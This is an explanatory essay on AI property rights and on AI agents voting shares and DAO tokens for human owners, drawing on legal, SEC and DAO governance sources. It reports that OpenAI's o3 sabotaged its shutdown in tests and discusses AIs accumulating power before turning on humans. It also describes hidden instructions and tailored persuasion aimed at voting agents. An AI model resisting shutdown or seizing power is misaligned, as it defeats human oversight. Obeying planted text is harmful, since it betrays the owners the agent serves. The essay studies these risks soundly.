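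A court can also punish an AI system that has money and future trade to lose, by fining it or banning it from a market. D'Souza (2026), the founder of an AI company, makes a similar business case in the essay *Principals*, arguing that people would trust an AI more if its own money and reputation were at stake. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems that own property to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. They would base the penalty on how much a breach helped the AI gain power instead of on the harm done so far.

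These rules would help most while humans could still enforce them, which is also when the AI is least dangerous. The article argues that rights could at worst delay a war, because war is practically certain without them. But that certainty depends on the payoffs in the table. If humans can keep AI systems under control, property rights add a risk and remove very little. According to the article, people would unite to withdraw the rights after an AI did something frightening, but an AI that waited until it was strong enough would give no such warning.

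### A stake in the same courts

One argument for letting AI systems own property comes from online debates about gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence by small steps as AI replaces people. It holds that AI owners would have reason to protect human property even if humans were much weaker than AIs. Suppose Ana owns 1,000 shares. She could not defend them against everyone else in the world, but she keeps them because nearly everyone gains from a legal system that protects property. AI owners would need that system too, to protect them from one another, and an AI that helped take Ana's shares would weaken the rule that protected its own. Ana could live off her investments, as a retired person does, even if nobody needed her work.

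*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) similarly argues that if many companies run by AI systems profit from trade, they have a reason to act together against one that goes rogue.

The weak point is that AI owners need a legal system that protects their own property, and such a system could leave Ana's unprotected. Critics in the same debates ask whether chimpanzees could have used a law to keep humans out of their forests. People have also used legal systems to protect some owners and rob others. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy Jewish merchants for their money. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to trade with Portuguese partners, because they could not recover loans from anyone the Inquisition had imprisoned.

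That example supports both sides of the argument, because the expropriation happened but also frightened other owners, whose wealth was tied up with the victims'. Ana would be safest if AI systems held the same kinds of assets as she did, through the same brokers and registers, so that nobody could cancel her claims without casting doubt on theirs. She would be much less safe if AIs traded mainly with each other, held their own kinds of assets and used their own courts.

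An AI that never stole anything might still end up owning nearly everything, because it could save and reinvest without ever retiring or dying. In an online discussion titled *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would not "pretty soon and pretty inevitably own all of the property". The reply on behalf of the paper pointed to comparative advantage and to cost disease, the tendency of industries that still depend on slow human labour to take up a larger share of the economy as other goods become cheap. These effects might keep wages up for some time, but an AI with few expenses could still accumulate assets faster than a person with living costs.

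The same authors' second paper bases its case for AI property on economic growth. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short version of that paper, compares AI systems that can't keep their earnings to serfs, who have little reason to work hard or invent anything. It cites research finding that the abolition of Russian serfdom raised the country's GDP by nearly 18%. If AIs consumed half of all resources but made the economy more than twice as large as it would otherwise be, humans would still be better off.

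If AI property raised annual growth from 3% to 5%, humans would need about 36 years to catch up with what they would have had without it, and only if the AIs' share stayed at half. The comparison with serfs is uncertain, because a developer can train an AI to work hard without pay, and no landlord could do that to a serf. The post's answer is that surveillance and punishment are harder and more expensive with AIs than with people.

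Its proposed remedy for inequality is to tax large fortunes, whether humans or AIs own them, and redistribute the money. Arbel and colleagues add that taxes may discourage AIs less than people, because AIs may not want leisure. The tax would have to be annual, because an inheritance tax would never apply to an owner that didn't die. Humans would also need to keep enough political power to collect it, so the scheme depends on the proposed ban on AI spending for political influence.

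### Welfare and the problem of copies

Some people would let AI systems own property for the systems' own sake. If an AI can fare well or badly, owning things might let it pursue its own goals and pay for the computers it runs on. This would be a reason to let it own property even if it posed no danger to anyone.

Salib and Goldstein think AI welfare is a poor basis for legislation. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough for a being to matter morally or whether it must also feel pleasure or pain, and scientists have no agreed test for either. People also tolerate factory farming, which suggests they won't give up much for the sake of other minds. But Salib and Goldstein see an advantage in property rights over rules against cruelty, because an AI may know better than humans what is good for it, and money would let it choose for itself.

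Concern for AI welfare doesn't by itself justify ownership, since the law protects animals from cruelty without letting them own anything, and a human trustee could hold money for an AI's benefit. Critics also fear that giving AI systems rights would make it illegal to shut them down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* replies that courts already balance human rights when they conflict and could do the same with AI rights. A right to own property is especially easy to reconcile with a shutdown, because a court could order a dangerous system switched off without ruling that it had never owned its property.

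A more serious difficulty is that AIs can be copied. If an AI's welfare entitles it to own property, an exact copy seems entitled to own property too, and one system could create a million new owners in a day. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to reproduce. In a company, copies would matter under any rule that applies per owner instead of per share. Under the SEC's rules, each shareholder may submit one proposal per meeting, so 1,000 copies that had each held $2,000 of stock for three years could submit 1,000 proposals, for a total investment of $2 million.

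Punishments such as fines may also fail to deter an AI system if its copies share its goals and keep their money. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told in the prompt that no other copy existed. This suggests at least some models treat a surviving copy as a partial substitute for themselves.

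One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which would own assets while AI systems run it. The systems would act through a digital key, and the law would treat anything signed with that key as the A-corp's act, however many copies were involved. Fines should work well because all the copies would depend on one pool of money, which would also give the AI in charge a reason to give control only to copies that share its goals. The proposal doesn't limit the number of A-corps, although registration fees and capital requirements would discourage people from forming thousands.

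An A-corp must have identifiable human owners, so it is much closer to Delaware's AIC than to the ownership that Salib and Goldstein propose. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues concede that a human owner might take all the assets as dividends and close the A-corp. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might instead pay its AIs a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals. But the AIs would then depend on the owner's goodwill, and the game shows why an AI might not want to rely on that. The A-corp therefore solves the problem of counting owners, but it gives up much of the protection against conflict that letting AIs own property was supposed to provide.

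### Property without a vote

None of these arguments shows that an AI owner needs to vote. In the game, peace benefits both sides because each keeps what it earns, and the payoffs would be the same if AI systems could never elect a director. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights for AIs. They note that foreign companies and non-citizens can enforce contracts in US courts without voting in US elections. They don't discuss shareholder votes, but a company could similarly separate ownership from voting.

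Suppose an AI system invests $10 million in non-voting shares, which Delaware law lets a corporation issue with the same dividends as ordinary shares. The system would share in the profits but have no say in who sat on the board. It would still vote on some changes to the company's charter that would harm its class of shares. But the voting shareholders could elect directors who favoured them over everyone else, and the AI would have to go to court to stop them.

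An AI could lend a company $10 million instead of buying non-voting shares in it. A loan fits the argument from enforceable trade better than a non-voting share does, because a lender has a contract, a fixed rate of interest and a right to sue if the company doesn't pay. The AI's fortune might also grow more slowly, because the AI would not benefit if the company became ten times more valuable.

Lenders still have some influence over a company. Loan agreements often forbid a company to merge or pay large dividends without the lender's consent. In a US bankruptcy, creditors vote by class on the plan to reorganise the company, and a creditor with more than a third of the claims in a class by value can block that class's approval. A law that gave AI systems only creditor claims would have to limit these powers as well, or the AI systems could gain control of companies that ran out of money.

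Legislators could also let AIs buy ordinary shares but suspend the votes while an AI holds them. That would increase the other shareholders' voting power. If AI systems owned 40% of a company, a human with 31% would have a majority of the remaining votes. An AI could also get around the rule by paying someone, say, $200 a month to hold the shares in their name.

Suspending votes would be even harder in a DAO, because its contract can't distinguish an AI's wallet from a person's. A DAO could issue non-voting tokens that paid out money, but its contract couldn't stop an AI agent from buying voting tokens.

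## The case for letting AI agents vote for human owners

An AI agent can also vote without owning anything, if an owner like Ana authorises it to vote her shares and tokens. Supporters point out that few small owners vote today, and that most people who invest through funds never get to choose how the fund votes. An agent that knew Ana's views could give her a real say in decisions where her say is now mostly nominal.

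### Five thousand decisions a year

Suppose Ana bought shares in 500 companies, and each put ten items to a vote every year. At ten minutes an item, those 5,000 decisions would take her 833 hours, or nearly 21 working weeks. Her few shares would almost never change a result, so she would be sensible not to vote. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*, calls this "rational apathy" and puts turnout at about 30% for retail investors (individuals who invest their own money), against roughly 77% for institutions.

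An agent could read all 5,000 proposals, compare them with what Ana had told it about executive pay or pollution, and fill in her voting forms. Her votes would have as little influence as before, but casting them would take her almost no time.

The gain would be largest where owners disagree. One saver in a fund may want to cut executives' pay while another would rather keep them happy. A manager who votes all the fund's shares the same way has to overrule one of them, but their agents could vote in opposite directions.

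The case for letting agents vote depends on whether they vote as their owners would. It also assumes that Ana has an opinion. She may care about pay but have no view on which accounting firm audits the company. An agent that infers a view from her emails is choosing for her, and abstaining would be more faithful to her.

### How fund managers came to rely on proxy advisers

Fund managers have the same problem on a larger scale, and they solved it by hiring proxy advisers, firms that recommend how investors should vote their shares and often handle the voting. Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, traces this practice to 1988, when the US Department of Labor told pension managers in a letter that voting was part of their fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in the interest of the people whose money they manage.

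The SEC adopted a similar rule for investment advisers in 2003. It said that failing to vote every proxy would not necessarily breach the duty, but most firms decided that voting on everything was safer. In 2004 SEC staff indicated, in letters they have since withdrawn, that advisers could avoid their own conflicts of interest by handing votes to a proxy adviser. Managers then began handing over ordinary votes too. Many now use a proxy adviser's recommendations as their default instructions, and a manager who disagrees has to override them.

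Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis have more than 90% of the proxy-advice market, according to the executive order that President Trump signed against them on 11 December 2025. In the order, Trump accused them of using their power to promote "radical politically-motivated agendas". He directed the SEC's chairman to consider making proxy advisers register as investment advisers and disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest. The chairman must also consider when investors who use the same proxy adviser become a "group", which US securities law can require to disclose its combined holdings.

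The order let proxy advisers stay in business. In October 2025, before Trump signed it, Glass Lewis announced that it would stop offering its standard recommendations to the whole market, according to Mayer Brown's *Glass Lewis Announces Changes To Its Voting Recommendations Beginning In 2027* (2025).

### What Proxy IQ does

JPMorgan's asset management business, which manages more than $4.5 trillion, has replaced proxy advisers with its own AI-powered system, Proxy IQ, for votes at US companies. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* cites a company memo describing JPMorgan as the first major investment firm to make this change. According to the memo, Proxy IQ will cover every part of the US voting process and collect and analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings.

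*New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* reports that Proxy IQ manages voting and gives recommendations to JPMorgan's portfolio managers. On that description, the managers keep the authority to decide, while Proxy IQ does the reading, recommending and paperwork. JPMorgan's memo, as reported, doesn't establish how often managers depart from a recommendation or whether the system submits a vote when nobody responds.

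Proxy IQ may make voting more varied if other managers build systems that reach different conclusions, but it doesn't return any choice to savers. If Ana has money in a JPMorgan fund, JPMorgan still votes the fund's shares, as it did when ISS and Glass Lewis supplied the advice. Proxy IQ works for JPMorgan, so an agent that worked for Ana would be a different product.

In a speech on 8 January 2026, Brian Daly, who heads the SEC's investment management division, recommended AI to investment advisers. He asked them to imagine an AI agent that could review hundreds of proxy statements, assess them against the adviser's "expressed values" and make recommendations almost for free. He also set conditions in the speech, which CLS Blue Sky Blog published as *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*. People would have to train the agents and review their output, and advisers would have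 to be able to audit them. AI would then be a tool that "enhances—not replaces—human judgment".

Daly was speaking for himself, not the Commission. His conditions also reduce the saving he promised. If a person spent ten minutes checking each recommendation for 3,000 meetings with ten items each, the review would take 5,000 hours. A firm would more likely check the contested votes and a sample of the rest, which seems reasonable as long as the system can identify the contested votes.

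Using AI probably doesn't reduce an adviser's responsibility. Under the SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2019), an adviser that takes a third party's input because of a conflict of interest still has to vote in the client's best interest. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said on 3 December 2026 that advisers remain responsible when they use proxy advisory firms, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). Advisers would presumably remain responsible if they replaced those firms with software.

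### When funds pass the vote on

Daly also praised fund managers who let investors direct their proportionate share of a fund's votes, which the industry calls pass-through voting. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the SEC accepted this arrangement in guidance of 2 December 2026. The SEC also accepted mirror voting, in which the adviser follows the result among other shareholders.

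Pass-through voting strengthens the case for agents more than any other change. If an index fund passed its votes on to its investors, Ana would face thousands of decisions she had never asked for. Fund managers can offer her a choice of ready-made voting policies, but an agent could apply her own. The fund would still own the shares, and the agent would have authority only over the votes that matched her stake in the fund.

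Funds may prefer to stop voting. Under the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, an adviser and a client with a passive strategy, such as an index fund, can agree that the adviser will never vote or will only abstain. Abstentions can count towards a quorum. The SEC cites research by Edwin Hu, Robert Bishop and Frank Partnoy, who found that about 3% of meetings would lack a quorum if index funds stayed away altogether. At the other meetings, the remaining voters, including small owners with agents, would have more influence.

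Shareholders may soon have less to vote on. In September 2026, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) proposed to repeal the federal rule on shareholder proposals and leave the matter to state law and companies' own documents. If companies then accepted fewer proposals, agents would save their owners less reading and have fewer chances to act on the owners' social views, which director elections and merger votes seldom raise directly.

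### Standing instructions to vote with the board

Retail voting programmes also let companies use the votes of shareholders who would not otherwise vote. A shareholder tells the company once to vote her shares as the board recommends at every future meeting. Federal rules normally limit a proxy to a single meeting, so Exxon Mobil asked SEC staff whether they would object to such a programme. On 15 September 2025 the staff replied that they would not recommend enforcement action.

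Arnold & Porter's *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program* (2025) lists the features the SEC staff relied on. Only retail investors can take part, and they have to opt in. They receive a reminder every year, can override the instruction before any meeting and can opt out. Proskauer's *Corp Fin Allows Auto Voting for Retail Shareholders* says the programme is free and covers people like Ana who hold shares through a broker. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Skadden Discusses SEC Grant of No-Action Relief for Retail Voting Program* notes that the SEC asked for comments on the idea in 2010, when it was called client-directed voting.

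Goldman Sachs received a similar letter on 28 September 2026 and Tesla received one the next day. Tesla's letter matters more because the staff said any company whose programme worked the same way could rely on it. Shareholders can join at any time of year, and Tesla envisages online hubs where they could join several companies' programmes at once. Hunter reports that companies made little use of such programmes in the 2026 voting season.

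Sidley, a law firm, has published a defence of standing instructions as a third choice for small investors, between reading every proxy and not voting. But the choice on offer is narrow, which can affect how much opposition is recorded. In 2025, Goldman's shareholders voted on $80 million in retention bonuses for its two top executives. For every 100 shares, holders of about 50 voted in favour, 25 voted against and 25 didn't vote, so opposition was about 33% of the votes cast. It would have fallen to 25% if all the absent holders had followed the board, but stayed at 33% if agents had voted for them and split like everyone else.

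Those are the extremes, since many absent holders would never enrol. But they explain why James McRitchie, a shareholder activist, called the programmes "blatantly one-sided". He wants investors to be able to give standing instructions based on their own priorities, such as climate protection or limits on pay.

SEC staff answered on 8 October 2026 that a company with a programme doesn't have to offer any instruction other than following the board, but that it may, subject to certain caveats, let shareholders follow a third party's voting recommendations.

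That third party could probably be an organisation that uses AI to write its recommendations. A pension group or a campaign could publish one list for each meeting, take responsibility for it and let shareholders decide whether to follow it. A personal agent like Ana's fits less well because it would produce recommendations for her alone, so the company would need a private channel to collect them before every meeting. The agent also has no legal personality, so it could not accept the programme's terms in its own name. The company decides whether to offer any third party, and a board has little reason to add one that might oppose it.

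Ana can avoid this problem by staying out of the programmes. Her agent can fill in her ordinary voting form before each meeting, provided her broker's terms allow software to use her account. Each form is a new instruction, so this complies with the one-meeting limit on proxies. She could also enrol in a company's programme as a fallback and let her agent override the board whenever it expected her to disagree. The board would then get her vote on routine matters, and the agent would need to contact her only about the exceptions.

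### AI delegates for DAOs

Token holders in DAOs have the same trouble keeping up. Most of them ignore the proposals or choose a delegate, and active delegates in large DAOs can spend many hours a week on the work. ForkLog's *Who Governs the Bots?* quotes the crypto entrepreneur Trent McConaghy, who suggested years ago that busy holders could "give control" to an AI delegate so that "we'd always get quorum". The delegate's votes might also reflect what the holders want, which is a better reason to use one than quorum alone, since any program can cast votes.

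Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued in February 2026 for letting AI agents vote for human owners. In his view, ordinary delegation puts a small group in charge and leaves owners with no influence once they have delegated their votes. He proposed that each owner have a personal agent that infers her preferences from her writing, conversations and direct statements, and votes accordingly. If an issue is important and her preference is unclear, the agent should explain the issue and ask her.

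This last step does the most to keep the owner in charge, but how well it works depends on how often the agent asks. If the agent faced 5,000 decisions a year and referred 1% of them to Ana, she would get about one question a week, which she could manage. At 20%, she would get nearly three a day and might start approving them without reading them.

Buterin's proposal was a design for others to build. He has also warned against letting AI allocate a DAO's money, because people would hide instructions amounting to "gimme all the money" wherever the AI might read them. Personal agents reduce this danger if they differ, because an attacker then has to fool many of them separately. Agents that share a model and a set of documents might all fall for the same trick.

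NEAR, a blockchain network, has an official plan to start with AI assistants, move on to AI delegates and end with an AI chief executive, according to Shreves in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*. NEAR's new voting system, the House of Stake, is running, but no AI delegate is known to have voted in it.

*Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 855 projects using data up to September 2026. Ten of them present agents as participants in governance, including Governatooorr, an AI delegate from the Autonolas project. Excluding Internet Computer, a general-purpose blockchain, the ten projects' tokens had a combined market value of $50 million, about 0.3% of the total for all 855. Shen and colleagues worked from the projects' own descriptions, which can't establish how Governatooorr voted, with how many tokens, or whether it still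 operates. They conclude that agents in governance "remain largely a blueprint".

### Event Horizon's record

Event Horizon is much better documented. It began as a pool for human voters with few tokens. In September 2024 the DAO that governs Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, agreed to lend the pool the voting power of 7,000,000 ARB, Arbitrum's governance token, for a year. The proposal, *Delegate to a public access, public good citizen enfranchisement pool*, was to "delegate (not grant)" the tokens, so the DAO's treasury still owned them and Event Horizon could vote with them but not spend them.

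According to Shreves, only 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal, against a target of 2,625 participants, so each voter controlled roughly 500,000 ARB or more. Event Horizon then moved to AI agents without first asking the DAO, and the number of votes rose to between 80 and 90 per proposal.

Event Horizon's *Technical specifications* describes a system in which each user gets one agent with its own wallet and one vote. When a DAO publishes a proposal, Event Horizon makes a copy of it and runs all the agents. Each agent receives the proposal, related discussion and a text about its user, containing a personality and a list of things the user has asked it to remember. The agent then votes for or against the proposal, or abstains, and writes down its reasons. The agents share one model and one store of documents, and differ only in the text about their users. Event Horizon keeps the keys to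 the agents' wallets and signs their votes.

Event Horizon's copy of the DAO's vote closes 24 hours before the vote itself, and the option with the most votes in the copy then receives the whole pool's voting power. Users can override their agents by voting manually, but the pool may still vote against a user even if her agent follows her wishes exactly.

| Proposal at Arbitrum | Votes in the pool for the winning option | Other votes in the pool |
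|---|---|---|
| Cut the pool's delegation to 100,000 ARB (2025) | 189 | 29 |
| Move 8,500 ether out of the treasury (2025) | 317 | 64 |
| Recalibrate pay for council members (2025) | 229 | 155 |

The last two results come from Goverland, a service that tracks DAO votes. In the vote on council pay, 40% of the pool's votes were against the proposal or abstentions, but under Event Horizon's rule they would have had no effect. The totals also don't separate votes that agents decided themselves from votes that people told their agents to cast.

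The pool's power was cut because of a challenge by L2BEAT, a research group and Arbitrum delegate. In May 2025 it objected that the DAO had approved a scheme for human voters, not AI agents. By then the pool was the DAO's 19th largest delegate, almost entirely because of the borrowed votes. L2BEAT asked the DAO to choose between leaving the delegation alone, cutting it to 100,000 ARB and ending it. The DAO chose the cut, and 6,900,000 ARB began returning to the treasury, according to an update in *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*.

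Most delegates who explained their votes were open to AI agents but objected to the change of purpose. In the replies to the proposal, which Sinkas had posted for L2BEAT, the delegate group SEEDGov asked who controlled the 187 active agents, given that only 18 people had voted in December. Others in the same discussion doubted AI voting itself. One delegate wrote that agents were too easy to fool, and another thought that replacing people defeated the purpose of a DAO. Event Horizon's founder supported the cut, and so did the pool's own voters, as the table shows.

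### What closed, and what the money figures mean

Shreves reports that at its peak Event Horizon ran more than 200 agents, which processed over $204 million in delegated votes. The number of agents is plausible, given the 187 that SEEDGov mentioned and the later votes of more than 380. The dollar figure is almost certainly a running total that counts the same tokens again at every vote. Even at $1 each, 7 million ARB would be worth only $7 million. In *Event Horizon*, a profile on Uniswap's forum, EventHorizon claims more than $500 million of voting power across about 700 proposals at nine DAOs, an average of roughly $700,000 per proposal. The agents never controlled $204 million at one time, and they couldn't spend the tokens delegated to them.

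Shreves also writes that Event Horizon's main delegation at Arbitrum expired around September 2025 and that this effectively ended the initiative. The DAO had already voted to take back nearly 99% of the delegated votes by June. Although the delegation clearly ended, Event Horizon may not have, since its pool recorded 384 votes on the council-pay proposal in mid-October.

The other closures are weak evidence about AI delegates. x23.ai, which shut in September 2025, summarised proposals and tracked delegates for human readers. Tally, which announced its closure in March 2026, provided voting software to more than 500 DAOs, and its chief executive blamed a change in US regulation that had made DAOs less eager to pay for governance. Polkassembly, a voting site for the Polkadot and Kusama networks, stopped active work after a vote to fund it failed. All three struggled to find someone to pay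 for a service that everybody could use, and a company selling AI delegates could easily have the same problem.

Event Horizon was also a poor test of Buterin's idea. Nearly all its voting power came from a treasury, so its agents were mostly not voting on behalf of the tokens' owners, and the pool merged their votes into one. A better test would give each agent only its owner's tokens, as the instructions from Realms already allow. If agents with 40% of the voting tokens then opposed a proposal or abstained, the DAO would count their votes that way.

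## Do AI agents vote as the owners would

When an AI agent has authority to vote for an owner such as Ana, researchers can check its votes against two standards. Agreement is how often the agent's vote matches the result of a past vote. Faithfulness is how often the agent's vote matches what a particular owner wants. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "voting preference fidelity" for a similar idea.

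An agent can score perfectly on agreement and very badly on faithfulness. Suppose ten people each hold 100 tokens in a DAO and vote on ten proposals. Seven of them support every proposal, while Ana and two others oppose every one, so all ten pass by 7 to 3. If each person instead had an agent that always voted in favour, every proposal would pass by 10 to 0, and the totals would not show that 30% of the owners objected. Every agent would match every result and score 100% for agreement, but Ana's agent would have voted against her wishes all ten times. A faithful agent would have opposed all ten proposals for her and scored zero for agreement.

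Agents also match the final result more easily as they cast more of the votes, because their own votes help decide it. If agents that vote alike held 90% of the tokens, they would match every result.

### DAO-AI

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap, Lido and Arbitrum. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and cast no real votes. For each proposal, it read the text and options, comments from the DAO's forum, and similar past proposals, along with how the token's price moved after them. It also saw the votes so far, including which option had led in each quarter of the voting period. It had to pick the option that would do most for the DAO's long-term growth. It had no owner's preferences to follow, so the experiment could only measure its agreement with the actual votes.

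| Proposals | Number | Agent matched the result | Human voters matched the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,383 | 92.5% | 76.6% |
| Yes/no, calling for a change | 2,553 | 99.1% | 94.3% |
| Other yes/no | 398 | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| Several options, calling for a change | 360 | 89.1% | 83.3% |
| Other proposals with several options | 71 | 35.7% | 42.1% |
| Contested | 156 | 54.2% | Not reported |

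The overall human figure is an average across people who had voted at least five times. When Capponi and colleagues weighted votes by tokens, the agent's lead shrank to 0.4 percentage points, with the agent at 91.2% and humans at 90.8%.

Most of these votes were easy to predict because the winning option took 94% of the voting power on average. In contested votes, where the winning option took 60% or less, the agent matched the result 54.2% of the time. This rose to 58.1% when there were only two options, where random guessing would match about 50%. A program that approved every proposal might have matched the results very often, but Capponi and colleagues don't report that comparison.

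Copying the proposer's vote is another simple rule that might have worked, since it would match a great many results without the agent having to read the proposal. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) studied 127,281 proposals on Snapshot and found that the option the proposer voted for received a share of the voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than other options did. About a third of that advantage came from the proposer's own tokens.

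The gap between 92.5% and 76.6% is evidence against using the agent as a substitute for an average voter, although Capponi and colleagues take it as support. Suppose Ana matched the result of yes/no votes 76.6% of the time and her agent matched it 92.5% of the time. They would disagree on roughly 16% to 31% of the proposals. People who vote against the winning side usually do so because they want a different outcome.

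The agent might also have known the results already. The running tallies explain little of its score, since it still matched 91.7% of results when it had to choose at the start, without tallies or discussion. Its training data are a bigger worry. DAO votes and the debates about them are public, so GPT-4o mini may have read about some of these results. Capponi and colleagues report no test for this, such as a separate analysis of proposals made after the model's training data ended. The agent's market data also covered the three days after each vote, and it is unclear from the description of the system whether the agent could see those data before choosing.

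Today, a stronger model would probably do better on the contested votes. But it would still be predicting what the DAO will decide, which doesn't help Ana much if she disagrees with the DAO.

Some researchers instead judge votes by their financial effect. *The AI Proxy Advisor* (2026) describes a model that predicts how the market would react if a proposal passed and if it failed, then recommends the vote with the better forecast. Ana might want her agent to vote this way, but she would have to tell it so. In most categories, the token's price rose after roughly half of the decisions DAO-AI endorsed, about as often as it rose after the decisions the DAOs made.

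### Shareholder proposals

Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, gave Meta's Llama 3.3 model 5,185 shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021, each with the sponsor's argument and the board's reply, and had it answer "For" or "Against". Its answers matched the recommendation of the proxy adviser ISS 71.7% of the time. For the 4,566 proposals that had a published ISS guideline, the match rose to 75.0% when the model was also given the guideline.

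ISS recommended "For" on 74.1% of the proposals, so a program that always answered "For" would have beaten the model's 71.7%. It would probably have beaten the 75.0% too. Lee and Souther note that ISS generally opposed proposals without a guideline, which implies that it supported at least 77% of those with one. Without the guidelines, the model opposed only 280 of the roughly 1,340 proposals that ISS opposed.

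A program can agree with ISS much more often than it agrees with shareholders. The average proposal won 31.2% of the votes, so the program that always answered "For" would have agreed with ISS about three-quarters of the time but with less than a third of the votes on an average proposal. The model's votes did give some indication of shareholder support. Among proposals that ISS supported, those that the model also supported won 40.2% of the vote, against 33.9% for the rest. That difference is useful for forecasting the results of a meeting, but it doesn't show how any one shareholder would vote.

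Lee and Souther controlled more carefully than Capponi and colleagues for what the model might have memorised in training. They removed the names of companies and other organisations from the documents, and the results hardly changed. A model might still recognise a well-known proposal from its wording, but ISS's recommendations are mostly behind a paywall, so they are less likely to be in the training data.

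The most worrying result is how much the votes depended on the model. Without the guidelines, Qwen3, a newer model from Alibaba, matched ISS only 31.7% of the time. Llama and Qwen3 must therefore have given opposite answers on at least 40% of the proposals, given the same documents and instructions. With the guidelines, Qwen3's score rose to 66.3%. If Ana gives her agent a written policy, her choice of supplier should matter less.

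### Standing in for one person

Testing whether an agent votes as its owner would requires the owner's own answers for comparison. *Who are you?* (2026) cites an experiment with digital twins, which are models set up to imitate particular people. Each twin was given more than 500 of its person's survey answers. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' responses and the people's own was only 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. The twins did only modestly better than a model that knew nothing about the person. The experiment did not cover votes on company business, and an agent that could ask its owner questions might do better, but 500 answers is far more than most owners would give.

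*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses a test closer to voting, which checks whether a twin can predict a person's view of policy proposals the person hasn't yet evaluated. Ana's agent would have to make the same kind of prediction before every meeting.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 746 people each divided a budget among four AI safety priorities in three ways. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of ten when they debated with AI agents directly, 6.9 when they sent an agent to debate after a short interview, and 6.1 when they gave their views to a single AI system that decided alone. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and had said nothing they would not have said. However, people can feel well represented by an agent that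 argues politely and loses, and one participant complained that their agent "was steamrolled".

*Habermolt* (2026) describes earlier work that uses a different definition, under which an agent is a good representative if the group reaches the outcome it would have reached with the person present. That makes sense for a committee of five but is almost useless for a small shareholder like Ana. Her 1,000 shares would hardly ever change the result, so her agent would almost always pass however it voted.

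### Why an agent votes wrongly

An agent often won't know what its owner thinks. If it guesses instead of asking or abstaining, the guess draws partly on the model's own leanings, and how much it does so can depend heavily on the instructions. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o how each of 100 invented American voters would vote on contested policies. Its predictions matched its own default answer 63% of the time. When it was asked instead to estimate what would serve each voter best, with most weight on the long term, its answers matched the default 83% of the time. The same change in instructions raised support for more immigration from 59% to 92%, averaged across four models.

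The same instruction also moved votes towards expert opinion on questions where experts mostly agree, such as cutting carbon emissions. Some owners would welcome that, but an owner who tells an agent to "do what's best for me" may be handing over more of the decision than she realises. Because the voters were fictional, nobody could ask them which vote they preferred.

An agent's record of its owner's preferences can also go out of date. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people's own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the debate and 13.9 points when an agent debated for them. An agent working from the opening interview would have argued for a budget its owner no longer wanted. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* proposes that owners update their views regularly, receive the agent's reasons for each vote and correct it when it misreads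 them. These corrections can improve later votes but usually come too late to change the current one.

Other people will try to influence the agent. Ordinary persuasion may be harder to guard against than hidden commands, because it is legal and looks like any other argument. Kekst CNC, a consultancy, expects AI to "reward tactics optimized for model consumption" in its report on contested board elections, *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* (2026). A campaigner can test drafts on the model that shareholders' agents use, but couldn't test them on a million shareholders. Lee and Souther found that longer proposals and supporting statements were more likely to win the model's support. ISS showed the same pattern, so the longer documents may simply have made better arguments.

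Errors are more serious when agents share a model, even if they are no more common. Suppose 1,000 owners have one vote each, 550 of them want a proposal to pass, and each agent votes as its owner would 90% of the time. If the agents make mistakes independently, the proposal will get about 540 votes and almost certainly pass. If they all make the same mistakes, they will all vote wrongly on one such proposal in ten, which will get only 450 votes and fail, even though each agent is still right 90% of the time.

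A model's supplier can also influence votes unintentionally. In *invisible coalition partner*, Barmettler (2026) put Swiss referendum questions to language models and found that one Mistral model approved 17% of them in German and 82% in Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers across languages 98% of the time. A supplier that replaces one model with another could therefore change thousands of votes at once, even if no owner changed their instructions. A supplier with a stake in a merger could also switch models deliberately to influence the vote on it.

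### What an audit could find

An auditor can easily catch an agent that disobeys clear instructions. If Ana's policy is to oppose every bonus above $10 million, software can compare her agent's votes with the policy. But when the agent has to use judgement, only Ana can say whether it was right, and she won't check 5,000 votes a year.

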